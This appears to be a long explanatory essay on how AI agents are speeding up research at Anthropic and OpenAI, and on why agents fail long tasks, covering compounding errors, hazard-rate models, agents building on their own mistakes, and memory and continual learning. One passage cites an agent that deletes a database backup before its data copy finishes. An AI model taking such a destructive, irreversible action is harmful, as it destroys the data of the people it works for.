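METR investigated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and published its findings on November 5. Its researchers had access to test scores of unreleased models, records of computing power and staff surveys. They also held about 15 interviews, according to thezvi, a newsletter that quotes the findings at length.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

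METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in the growth rate. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly helped people with their research and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this might soon change.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report of about 100 pages, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make its work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others speed up too.

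The public evidence is consistent with a smaller acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez also reports METR's reply that the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously.

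Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with its competitors' progress, and METR says the company may partly have been catching up. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Another economist, Karthik Tadepalli, expected public data to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced of it.

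OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. On OpenAI's version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured for the leading models since late 2024, and the two indexes use different benchmarks. Heavy use of agents therefore doesn't guarantee that progress will double.

Anthropic now seems to accept the higher estimate. Its safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year, and its public risk report in August put the acceleration below that. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." According to Rodriguez, METR got 1.97 when it analyzed Anthropic's private numbers, and the company has since stated in a filing for its stock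 market launch that it has crossed the threshold.

### Why research can speed up without long autonomous tasks

An agent can save time even on tasks it often fails, as in the earlier example of an eight-hour task. If an agent succeeds 46% of the time, which was OpenAI's October rate, and its work takes 20 minutes to check, a researcher would save about a third of her time on three-hour tasks. This assumes that she can notice a failure in 20 minutes, which isn't always true when the work only looks finished.

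A whole project can also go faster when agents do only the short tasks in it. If a fraction f of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours. She spends 25 of them on tasks of less than an hour each, such as writing scripts and checking runs, and 15 on deciding what to do and what the results mean. If agents cut the 25 hours to five, including her time to check their work, the project takes 20 hours, half as long as before, even though no agent has worked on a task longer than an hour. But if her other 15 hours stay the same, the project can go at most 2.7 times as fast, even if the short tasks take no time at all.

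The formula also makes the largest claims by staff look doubtful. Anthropic's employees guessed at a twelvefold speed-up, which would require that less than a twelfth of their original work remain untouched. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. This is also a guess by employees, and therefore weak evidence, but it fits the other figures.

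In a May review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, later tried to estimate this effect from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that this would more than double a researcher's output if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Under the formula for software releases based on Demirer and colleagues' elasticity, with its illustrative equal weights, eight times as much code would yield only 26% more output. The result depends mostly on how well additional code can make up for a shortage of human effort, which nobody has measured for AI research.

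Agents also let researchers try more ideas. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found very promising research directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. As on RE-Bench, this approach can succeed even when most attempts fail, as long as it is easy to tell which one worked.

METR's figure of 1.9 describes progress on well-specified tasks with easily checked results. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on such tasks while improving more slowly on vague, connected work. METR gives this as a reason its index might exaggerate the real improvement.

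## Whether compounding errors explain the shortfall

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only 35% of those that would take four to eight. A common explanation for this kind of decline is that errors compound. A longer task has more steps at which an agent can make a mistake, and one unrepaired mistake can ruin the result. If this explained most of the shortfall, agents would mainly need to make fewer mistakes and repair more of them.

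### Two hundred steps

In the simplest version, a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake is fatal. Then

success = pⁿ

Suppose two days of work on an export job take an agent 200 steps, and it gets each step right 99% of the time. It would finish without a mistake only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

The picture changes if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs a share r of them, the formula becomes

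success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right on the first try would finish the job 37% of the time if it repaired half of its mistakes, and 82% of the time if it repaired nine out of ten. The engineer also relied on repair when she tracked down her duplicate rows.

Agents have become better at recovering from their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR compared failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and a newer model, and found that the newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating failed actions. But some mistakes can't be undone. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a database backup before it has finished copying the data.

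People often cite compounding as a reason to doubt that agents will ever manage long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same formula also gives a reason for optimism. Solving it for the number of steps an agent can complete with a chance of success s gives

n = ln s / ln p

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% gives it the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, therefore lets the agent manage tasks ten times as long.

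### Ord's half-life

It is hard to say how many steps a real task has. Toby Ord therefore used METR's measure of length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time, provided that it hasn't failed already. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life h:

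success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as METR's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This model makes a prediction that METR's data can test. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which 2^(−t/h) equals 0.8. Taking logarithms gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322h, and therefore

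50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon = 1/0.322 ≈ 3.1

The ratio should be 3.1 for every agent. The best model in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He also found that his curve, which has one fewer parameter than METR's, fitted METR's results roughly as well.

Other measurements fit less well. METR's 2025 paper reports ratios between 4 and 6, the shared slope from March 2026 gives 5, and the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 10. These are all above the 3.1 that a constant hazard rate predicts, whereas noise alone would push some below it. Agents do worse on short tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts, and better on long ones.

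In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter, k:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's original model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates for AI models cluster around 0.6 and have barely changed over the years, while the estimate for METR's human testers is 0.37. The table compares three workers who all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

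| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI model (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

With k at 0.6, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon, which is within the measured range. Ord was convinced because k was clearly below 1 for every model. On his new view, errors still add up, but more and more slowly, so an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, perhaps because it has understood the problem by then.

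### Uneven tasks

The same data have another explanation, which Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate within each task, but the rate is lower on some tasks than on others. Its half-life is ten hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half. Across all tasks, this agent has a 50% horizon of 2.6 hours and an 80% horizon of 38 minutes, a ratio of about 4. If the half-lives are 100 hours and one hour, the ratio is almost 7.

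Once tasks are a few hours long, this agent fails nearly all the ones that don't suit it. Beyond that length, longer tasks lower its success only on the ones that do suit it, and there success falls slowly. The hazard rate therefore appears to fall in the combined curve, even though it is constant within each task.

METR's repeated runs favor the explanation that some tasks are harder for a model than others. Of the tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 passed about a third in all six runs and failed another third in all six. If it had a 50% chance of success on each task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). A hazard rate that changes during a task can't produce this pattern, because every run of the task goes through the same change.

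Zhao (2026) proves more generally, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that if the ratio between the two horizons on METR's type of curve is 4 or more, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates. Most of METR's measured ratios are in this range, so they can't show that the hazard rate falls within a task.

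Differences between tasks also change what an 80% horizon means. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allows tasks that take people the same time to differ in difficulty. According to Zhao's summary, the 80% horizon for a task of typical difficulty then differs about tenfold from the horizon averaged over all tasks. A manager who knows which kinds of task suit her agent could therefore delegate much longer tasks of those kinds than the average suggests.

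But differences between tasks don't rule out compounding within each task. Compounding may even produce them, by turning a small difference in accuracy per step into a large difference in completion rate. Suppose two tasks each take 200 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99.99% of the time on the first task and 98% on the second. It will complete the first task about 98% of the time and the second about 2%, so in six runs of each it will usually pass the first every time and fail the second every time.

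An agent that lacks one essential piece of knowledge would also fail the second task every time, so a record of passes and failures would look the same in both cases. A falling hazard rate would not rule out compounding either, since each extra hour would still add some risk.

### Two runs of the same task

Zhao got more information from METR's data by looking at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If the hazard rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so both short runs should succeed as often as the one long run does. If the hazard rate rises during a task, the second hour of the long run is riskier than the first, so two successes on the short task should be more common than one on the long task. If it falls, they should be less common.

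If the hazard rate were constant, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row would be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4, averaged over the models METR tested, which points to a rising hazard rate.

Zhao's own results point the same way, though less firmly. No model had a 95% confidence interval entirely within the range for a falling hazard rate. In METR's older data, when Zhao compared runs from separate batches, the intervals for the five strongest models were all entirely within the range for a rising hazard rate. In the newer data, the same was true of three of the five strong models that had enough such runs. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks with measured human times, it was true of none of the ten strongest models.

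A rising hazard rate would mean that compounding is worse than the simple formula suggests. However, Zhao's method assumes that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder for agents in other ways, the results could look the same even if the hazard rate stayed constant during each task. AI assistants did much of the mathematics in the preprint, and although Zhao reports checking the proofs, others have yet to confirm them. The evidence so far doesn't support Ord's claim that the hazard rate falls during a task, but it isn't strong enough to establish that the rate rises.

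### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Researchers can avoid this problem by making the same task longer. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that can have any number of steps, all equally easy. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −40, the total after both words is −28. The model needs no plan and no outside knowledge, so any failures must come from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

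Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But even the best one in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models made more mistakes per turn as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier turns in the models' context. When they made every earlier answer correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made, including the larger models. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so earlier mistakes make another mistake more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Asking the models to check their answers didn't fully prevent it, but removing earlier turns from their context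 reduced it.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not have this weakness. For Qwen3's reasoning versions, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning never referred to those answers. Their training may also have helped, because reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than plausible continuations of the text.

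Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

GPT-5's result implies that it made a mistake in only about one step in 10,000. On Li and colleagues' benchmark of long terminal tasks, the average run had about 239 rounds of commands and replies. At GPT-5's error rate, such mistakes would ruin about 2% of these runs, but the agents failed 94% of them. The comparison is loose because a round of programming is much harder than adding a number. Still, careless slips this rare in simple steps can't explain much of the failure. Harder decisions, such as finding the cause of a fault or judging whether the work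 is finished, must account for more of it. The time limit also ended most of the failed runs.

### When an agent inherits its own mistakes

A coding agent can't ignore a faulty function it wrote earlier as easily as a reasoning model can ignore a wrong total from an earlier turn, because the function is still in the program when the agent starts the next part.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, argue that researchers should separate this effect from ordinary compounding. They propose splitting a long task into stages and testing the same agent on each stage from a correct starting point. Multiplying its success rates gives the expected success on the whole task, which can be compared with what the agent achieves when it does everything in one run:

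horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

Suppose an agent has to make four separate repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. If compounding were the only factor, it would complete all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it actually does so only 10% of the time, the residual is 1.41 (the natural log of 0.41/0.10), and something besides compounding has cut its success rate to about a quarter of the expected rate. A residual of zero would mean that compounding explains the whole decline. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better in the full run than compounding alone would allow, for example because it goes back and repairs earlier mistakes.

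Peng and colleagues proposed this but ran no experiments. None of the studies they reviewed made the full comparison, but some came close. ChainSWE gives agents 100 series of bugs to fix, 304 bugs in all, with each series drawn from a single project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Ordinary compounding can't explain this difference, because it lowers the chance of fixing a whole series but not the chance of fixing each bug.

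If agents fixed each bug 58.9% of the time, compounding alone would lower their chance of fixing all three bugs in a series to about 20%. The agents' earlier changes reduce the per-bug rate to 36.5%, which would lower that chance to about 5%. These estimates are rough because they treat the bugs as independent and equally hard, which they are not.

Almost half of the agents' failures on later bugs (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when they started from correct code. Some of these failures may have been bad luck, since an agent that fixes a bug once won't necessarily fix it again.

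SWE-Milestone found an even larger gap. Agents scored about 80% or more when they did each stage of a project from a correct starting point, but the best score was 38% when they had to build on their own work. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one agent's score fell from 93% to 21%. Part of this gap could be ordinary compounding, because an agent that fails at an early stage may be unable to complete the stages that depend on it. Separate stages can also make the job easier by showing the agent how to divide it up, or by giving it more total time.

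Code quality can also decline. In SlopCodeBench, where agents had to keep extending their own programs, the structure of the code deteriorated in 77% of runs, and no agent completed any of the 36 problems. Human engineers also find messy code hard to extend, but a colleague's review can remove some of the mess before they build on it.

### Different failures on longer tasks

If longer tasks only gave agents more chances to make the same mistakes, the mix of mistakes should stay the same as tasks get longer. Wang and colleagues tested this in more than 3,100 runs of versions of GPT-5 and Claude, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the smallest number of actions needed to complete it, so repeating a failed command didn't make a task count as longer. For example, buying headphones for under $200 on a website takes at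 least eight actions.

Researchers made tasks longer by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks, then used a language model to sort the failures into seven types. As the tasks grew longer, planning mistakes and memory lapses, such as forgetting a condition in the instructions, made up a larger share of the failures.

This suggests that long tasks are harder in ways that the formula pⁿ, with the same p for every step, leaves out. But the longer tasks also had more conditions to remember and more parts to put in order, so the result may reflect difficulty as much as length. The labels are uncertain too. On a sample of 40 runs, the model's labels agreed well with a human expert's, but two human experts agreed less well with each other. A run could also have several types of failure, and the labels don't show which came first.

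### How much compounding can account for

Compounding matters most when errors go unnoticed. The port of Bun succeeded despite thousands of compiler errors because the compiler listed them for the agents to fix. Opus 4.6 likewise passed far more LongCLI-Bench tasks once it could see its test results, which means that many of its failures were mistakes it could fix.

Other failures don't take many steps. Once the TabPFN agent had rejected all its approaches on the first day, it would have written a poor paper even if it had made no mistakes afterwards.

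OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of failure contributes. Its two groups of tasks have midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the second about twice the first. If the chance of failure per hour were constant, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply 21% (0.46²) on the longer ones, but the agents achieved 35%. A large share of their failures must therefore have had little to do with the length of the task.

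OpenAI's October figures are consistent with errors compounding at a constant rate if the agent has a half-life of about seven hours on 60% of requests and the other 40% are hopeless whatever their length, because they are too vague or require something it can't do.

| Length of task | Successes | Failures on hopeless requests | Failures from compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 46% | 40% | 14% |
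| 5.7 hours | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Three working days (24 hours) | 6% | 40% | 54% |

On this estimate, compounding causes about a quarter of the failures on the shorter tasks and two fifths on the longer ones. It becomes the main cause only in projects that last for days. These shares include any damage that agents do to their own later work, which the figures can't separate from ordinary compounding.

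The estimate fits two unknowns to two numbers, so it will always match them, and other explanations would match them too. Researchers may also give agents only the long tasks they expect to go well, which would make length look less harmful than it is. The three-day row is the least certain because it lies far outside the data. METR's type of curve, fitted to the same two success rates, gives 17% there instead of 6%.

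## Whether missing memory explains the shortfall

The estimate based on OpenAI's October figures implies that agents fail 40% of requests regardless of length. Compounding errors can't explain those failures, but missing memory might. An agent new to a company may fail even a short task because it lacks a single fact, such as which dataset has faulty labels or why a team gave up on an idea last spring. An engineer who has worked there for three years already knows many such facts.

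### Three kinds of memory

"Memory" can mean keeping track of the current run, carrying notes from one session to the next, or permanently learning a project or skill.

An agent's context window holds its current run. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, compares the window to a person's working memory in *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He says a model gives roughly correct answers about a book from its training data, but does much better with the chapter in its window.

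Patel compared how much data a model stores per token in its weights and in its context window. Meta trained its Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights hold about 0.07 bits per training token. When the model runs, it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its window, or 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, and a token, often just a fragment of a word, doesn't contain 320 kilobytes of information. But they help explain why models recall a file in the window so much better than one from their training.

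An agent keeps only what it or its scaffold saved in files from one session to the next. It also has to open the right file at the right moment and ignore the others. According to the online essay *When Memories Get Good*, earlier models often brought up saved notes where they didn't belong. In the essay's informal test, Kimi K2.5 still did this, while Claude ignored the irrelevant note.

To learn permanently, a model would have to change its weights as it works, or do something equivalent. Researchers call this continual learning. Today's agents don't do it in ordinary use, so an agent that has finished a hundred jobs starts the next one with the weights it had before the first. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Developers can train a model further on a company's work,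 but simple methods often damage abilities it already had.

### Patel's case and Karpathy's

The best-known version of the argument comes from a June essay by Patel (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building language model tools for his podcast to rewrite transcripts, pick out clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, which should suit a language model well, but he rated the results five out of ten.

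Patel's human editors have become very good because they notice small things, think about what the audience likes and change how they work. A model can do some of this within a session. When Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs and showed them to the model, its next suggestions improved, but it lost that understanding of his taste when the session ended.

He compares writing better instructions to teaching the saxophone through notes. The teacher sends each student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying the piece. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

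Patel expected summaries of earlier work to be a poor replacement for such experience, especially outside software engineering, where less of the work is text. He had seen the problem in programming too. After compaction, Claude Code would often undo a hard-won optimization because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

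In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that AI companies pay to train models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models could soon pick up such skills at work. He accepts that it may be cheaper to teach a common tool once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately, but much of a job is specific to one employer. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that he could easily train a model to do that. Patel replies that a lab can't build a new training program for every such task, and doesn't need one for a human employee. He expected the first products described as continual learning to appear in 2026, and human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

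Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel later in 2025, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Karpathy's view in October 2025 was similar but broader. He said that agents couldn't do an intern's job, and his reasons included their lack of continual learning, limited intelligence and poor use of computers. He thinks people build up a kind of context window during the day and distill part of it into their brains while they sleep, but models have no such phase. He suggested that future models might review each day's events and store the lessons in a small set of extra weights for each user. He expected fixing all these problems to take about a decade.

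Four months later he had changed his mind about coding agents, though he didn't withdraw what he had said about learning. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that agents hadn't really worked before December 2025 and "basically work since", because the models were better, more persistent and more coherent over long tasks. In his example, reported by The Decoder, an agent took 30 minutes to build a video analysis dashboard that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

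Karpathy wrote this post in February 2026 and joined Anthropic that May (Fortune, 2026), so he did not yet have a job there that might have biased him. The post also weakens the memory explanation for software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the company was still working on continual learning, so coding agents had improved enough to change Karpathy's mind without it.

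### Newcomers and maintainers

People also work more slowly on projects they don't know. For the 2025 paper that introduced time horizons, METR had outside contractors fix issues in its own code, and they took several times as long as its maintainers.

METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task in its suite as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

Suppose maintainers are five times as fast as newcomers. An agent with a 40-hour horizon then has a 50% chance of completing a job that takes a newcomer 40 hours and a maintainer eight. A manager who knows only the maintainer's time might look up eight hours on METR's curve. With the slope that best fits all models, she would overestimate the agent's chance of success at 80%.

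At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fivefold difference equals a little over eight months of progress. If the trend continued and also held for real projects, unfamiliarity would delay agents in reaching any given level by less than a year.

The comparison between contractors and maintainers may also overstate how much memory would help an agent. The maintainers may have been better programmers, or may have known what the person who wrote the issue wanted. An agent can also read a large program in minutes, so being new to the code may hurt it less than it hurts a contractor.

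METR's tasks are self-contained, and the human testers know as little about them beforehand as the agents do. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 still fails about a third of the tasks that take a person four hours. A lack of prior experience with the project can't explain those failures, though people may learn more during the four hours than the model does. Missing project knowledge better explains why agents do so much worse on OpenAI's real research tasks than on METR's suite. METR also suggested it as one reason for the slowdown in its randomized trial, whose developers knew their projects very well.

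### Conversations that nobody recorded

In *The Conversations Beneath the Code*, Kim (2026) argues that agents have trouble with long projects because some of what they need to know was never written down, so they can't learn it by reading the code and its documentation. Engineers form their understanding of a project in design reviews, handovers and chat threads, mostly before anybody opens a coding agent. The agents' training data contains the resulting code and sometimes the prompts, but not the conversations.

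Kim gives the example of an engineer who has to set up Apache Airflow, a program that schedules data jobs, in a new group of data centers. Some of the settings are in the code, and others can only be found by inspecting the running machines. One fact is known only to the team that enlarged the cluster the previous Tuesday. If the engineer has just come from a meeting about that change, she mentions it in her prompt and the agent succeeds. Otherwise, the agent assumes the documented settings are current and fails, possibly without anyone noticing.

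Kim proposes to record such conversations and train models on them. Teams of four to six professionals would run fictional companies for one to three weeks per project, with their messages, meetings and code recorded. Individual experts would also work through tasks on camera and explain their reasoning afterwards, for roughly $1,000 per four-hour session. Kim thinks AI companies could collect the data within 12 to 18 months.

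This is a position paper, and some of its evidence was already old in May 2026. It says frontier models succeed less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than four hours, a figure from METR's original 2025 paper. METR estimated in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than half of eight-hour tasks. Agents made most of that progress without the recordings Kim wants.

The proposed training also wouldn't supply the missing fact in the example. A model trained on recordings from a fictional company could learn to ask whether the documentation is up to date, but it wouldn't learn what a real company changed last Tuesday. To find that out, the agent needs access to the meeting or a person to ask. A contractor with a perfect memory would have the same problem on his first day, and would probably ask a colleague.

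Kim also cites APEX-SWE, a benchmark on which the leading models solve 30% to 40% of two types of task on the first attempt. Its designers found that the models' biggest weakness was failing to distinguish what they had assumed from what they had checked. Better memory wouldn't fix that either, since the agent in the Airflow example could have inspected the machines but didn't.

### Changing the memory and keeping the model

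The direct way to measure the effect of memory is to give one model the same tasks with different amounts of memory. Suppose an agent completes 30% of a set of long tasks when its scaffold compacts the history, 40% when it can see the full history, and 50% when it also has perfect notes about the project. Compaction then accounts for ten percentage points of the shortfall, and missing project knowledge for another ten. The agent's failures on the remaining half of the tasks must have other causes.

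Real comparisons rarely isolate memory this well, because a new scaffold usually changes an agent's tools and recovery rules too. Chen and colleagues, whose survey covers 1,547 papers, say that one of the field's most important open measurement problems is working out how much of an agent's ability to do long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

More memory doesn't always help. In the experiment with running totals, some models did better when they could see fewer of their earlier turns. The apparent memory limit in Claude Sonnet 4.5's long runs was largely a tendency to stop early, which mostly disappeared in the next model.

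Compaction loses information, and the losses add up. In June 2025, Patel described Claude Code as summarizing its session about every half hour. Suppose each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a certain detail, such as the reason for an optimization. After eight hours and 16 summaries, the chance that the detail survives is 44% (0.95¹⁶). With a context window five times as large, the same run needs about three summaries, and the chance rises to 86%. Saving the detail in a file protects it from this loss, but the agent still has to recognize that the file is worth opening.

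### Failures with the information in view

LongCLI-Bench gives agents a document that states what the program must do and which location the tests will check. Feng and colleagues had people revise any document found to be ambiguous or incomplete. The projects average 104 files and more than 15,000 lines of code, or around 150,000 tokens at ten tokens per line. Agents still stalled on most tasks before completing 30% of the work.

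The early failures suggest that agents often chose a bad approach or carried it out badly from the start. If forgetting were the main problem, they should start well and get into trouble later, once the run had outgrown their context. Some of these tasks are chains in which each step depends on the last, so a single early mistake can keep the score low. A plan from a human expert more than tripled Opus 4.6's pass rate. The requirements were already in the document, so the plan mainly added a good way of meeting them.

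Feng and colleagues did see one sign of lost context. In 12% to 30% of cases, the agents broke at least one step that had previously worked, though on average they kept more than 98% of those steps intact. The researchers think agents lose track of the rest of the program while working on a new feature, and better memory within the run might prevent some of this damage.

Karpathy ran into a different kind of failure in 2025 while building nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a chatbot. The training runs on eight GPUs, which have to keep their results in sync. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own, and the coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. The whole program was short enough for him to paste into GPT-5 Pro, so its size was hardly the obstacle. He thought the models' memory of how people normally write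 such code, learned from the internet, got in the way of understanding his.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a broader objection in a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay. He agreed that learning on the job was valuable and that the lack of it might well be what limited the podcast tools. But agents at the time couldn't match what a software engineer does in three hours, which is too little time for most engineers to learn much about a new job. He thought the agents usually fell short because they were confused or bad at working as agents.

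Greenblatt also says that people learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjusting. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but he considers both to be differences of degree that are shrinking. If he is right, better memory depends on better judgment. The agent that tried to build an alarm for TabPFN rejected all its ideas on the first day after weak tests. If it had been able to learn permanently, it might have kept the conclusion that no such alarm was possible.

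### Whether long contexts and notes could be enough

Amodei doubts that agents need continual learning to do most software work. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that a model can take a million tokens into its context, which a person would need days or weeks to read. A new employee might need six months to understand a large program that the model simply reads. He said that unfamiliarity with the code isn't one of the main complaints he hears about Claude Code.

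Patel answered that software is a special case because the code serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his own point, since an agent can then get what it needs by reading. The two therefore disagree less about programming than about jobs such as video editing.

Amodei sells coding agents, and evidence from outside his company is less favorable. At least up to early 2026, being able to read an old codebase didn't replace knowing it. Agents have written functions that a project already had, and at the software company that He and colleagues studied, the gains from AI were barely visible in older repositories.

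By a rough estimate, an experienced engineer has built up far more context than GPT-6.2 Astra can take in at once. Suppose the engineer with the slow exports reads, hears and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens per working day. Her four days on that task come to 160,000 tokens, which fit easily in the model's context window. Her three years at the company, at 230 working days a year, come to 27.6 million tokens, about 30 times the model's input limit. At Llama 3's 320 kilobytes per token, an agent would need almost nine terabytes of fast memory to hold all three years in context, though newer models may store tokens more compactly.

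Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem rather than a research problem. Patel pointed out that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then much more slowly. He added that users say models make worse use of very long contexts. Amodei replied that this worse use can happen when a developer trains a model on shorter contexts than it offers to customers. Training on longer contexts would help but is harder.

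But an agent wouldn't need all three years. The part that matters for the export job might fit on a few pages about the queue, the permission check and whom to ask. Agents already seem able to make good use of written records, since they succeeded on 72% of technical questions in OpenAI's October figures.

It is hard to know in advance what belongs in the notes. The engineer probably wouldn't have written down the queue's thirty-minute limit, because she didn't know it mattered until it caused her duplicate rows. But an agent that investigates as well as she did can recover many facts it never saved.

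Forecasts of when AI will learn on the job differ widely. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that written notes and longer contexts will become a useful form of continual learning during 2026 and 2027. In February 2026, Amodei thought there was a good chance that continual learning itself would be solved within one or two years. He gave roughly even odds that within one to three years AI would be as good as a video editor who had worked for Patel for six months. Two months earlier, Patel had predicted that it would take another five to ten years.

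A company could test how much notes help in its own work by giving one agent twenty jobs in a row on the same program and letting it keep notes, while giving the same jobs to agents that start each one without notes. If the agent with notes needs fewer and fewer corrections compared with the others, it is learning the project in the sense that matters to an employer, even though its weights never change.
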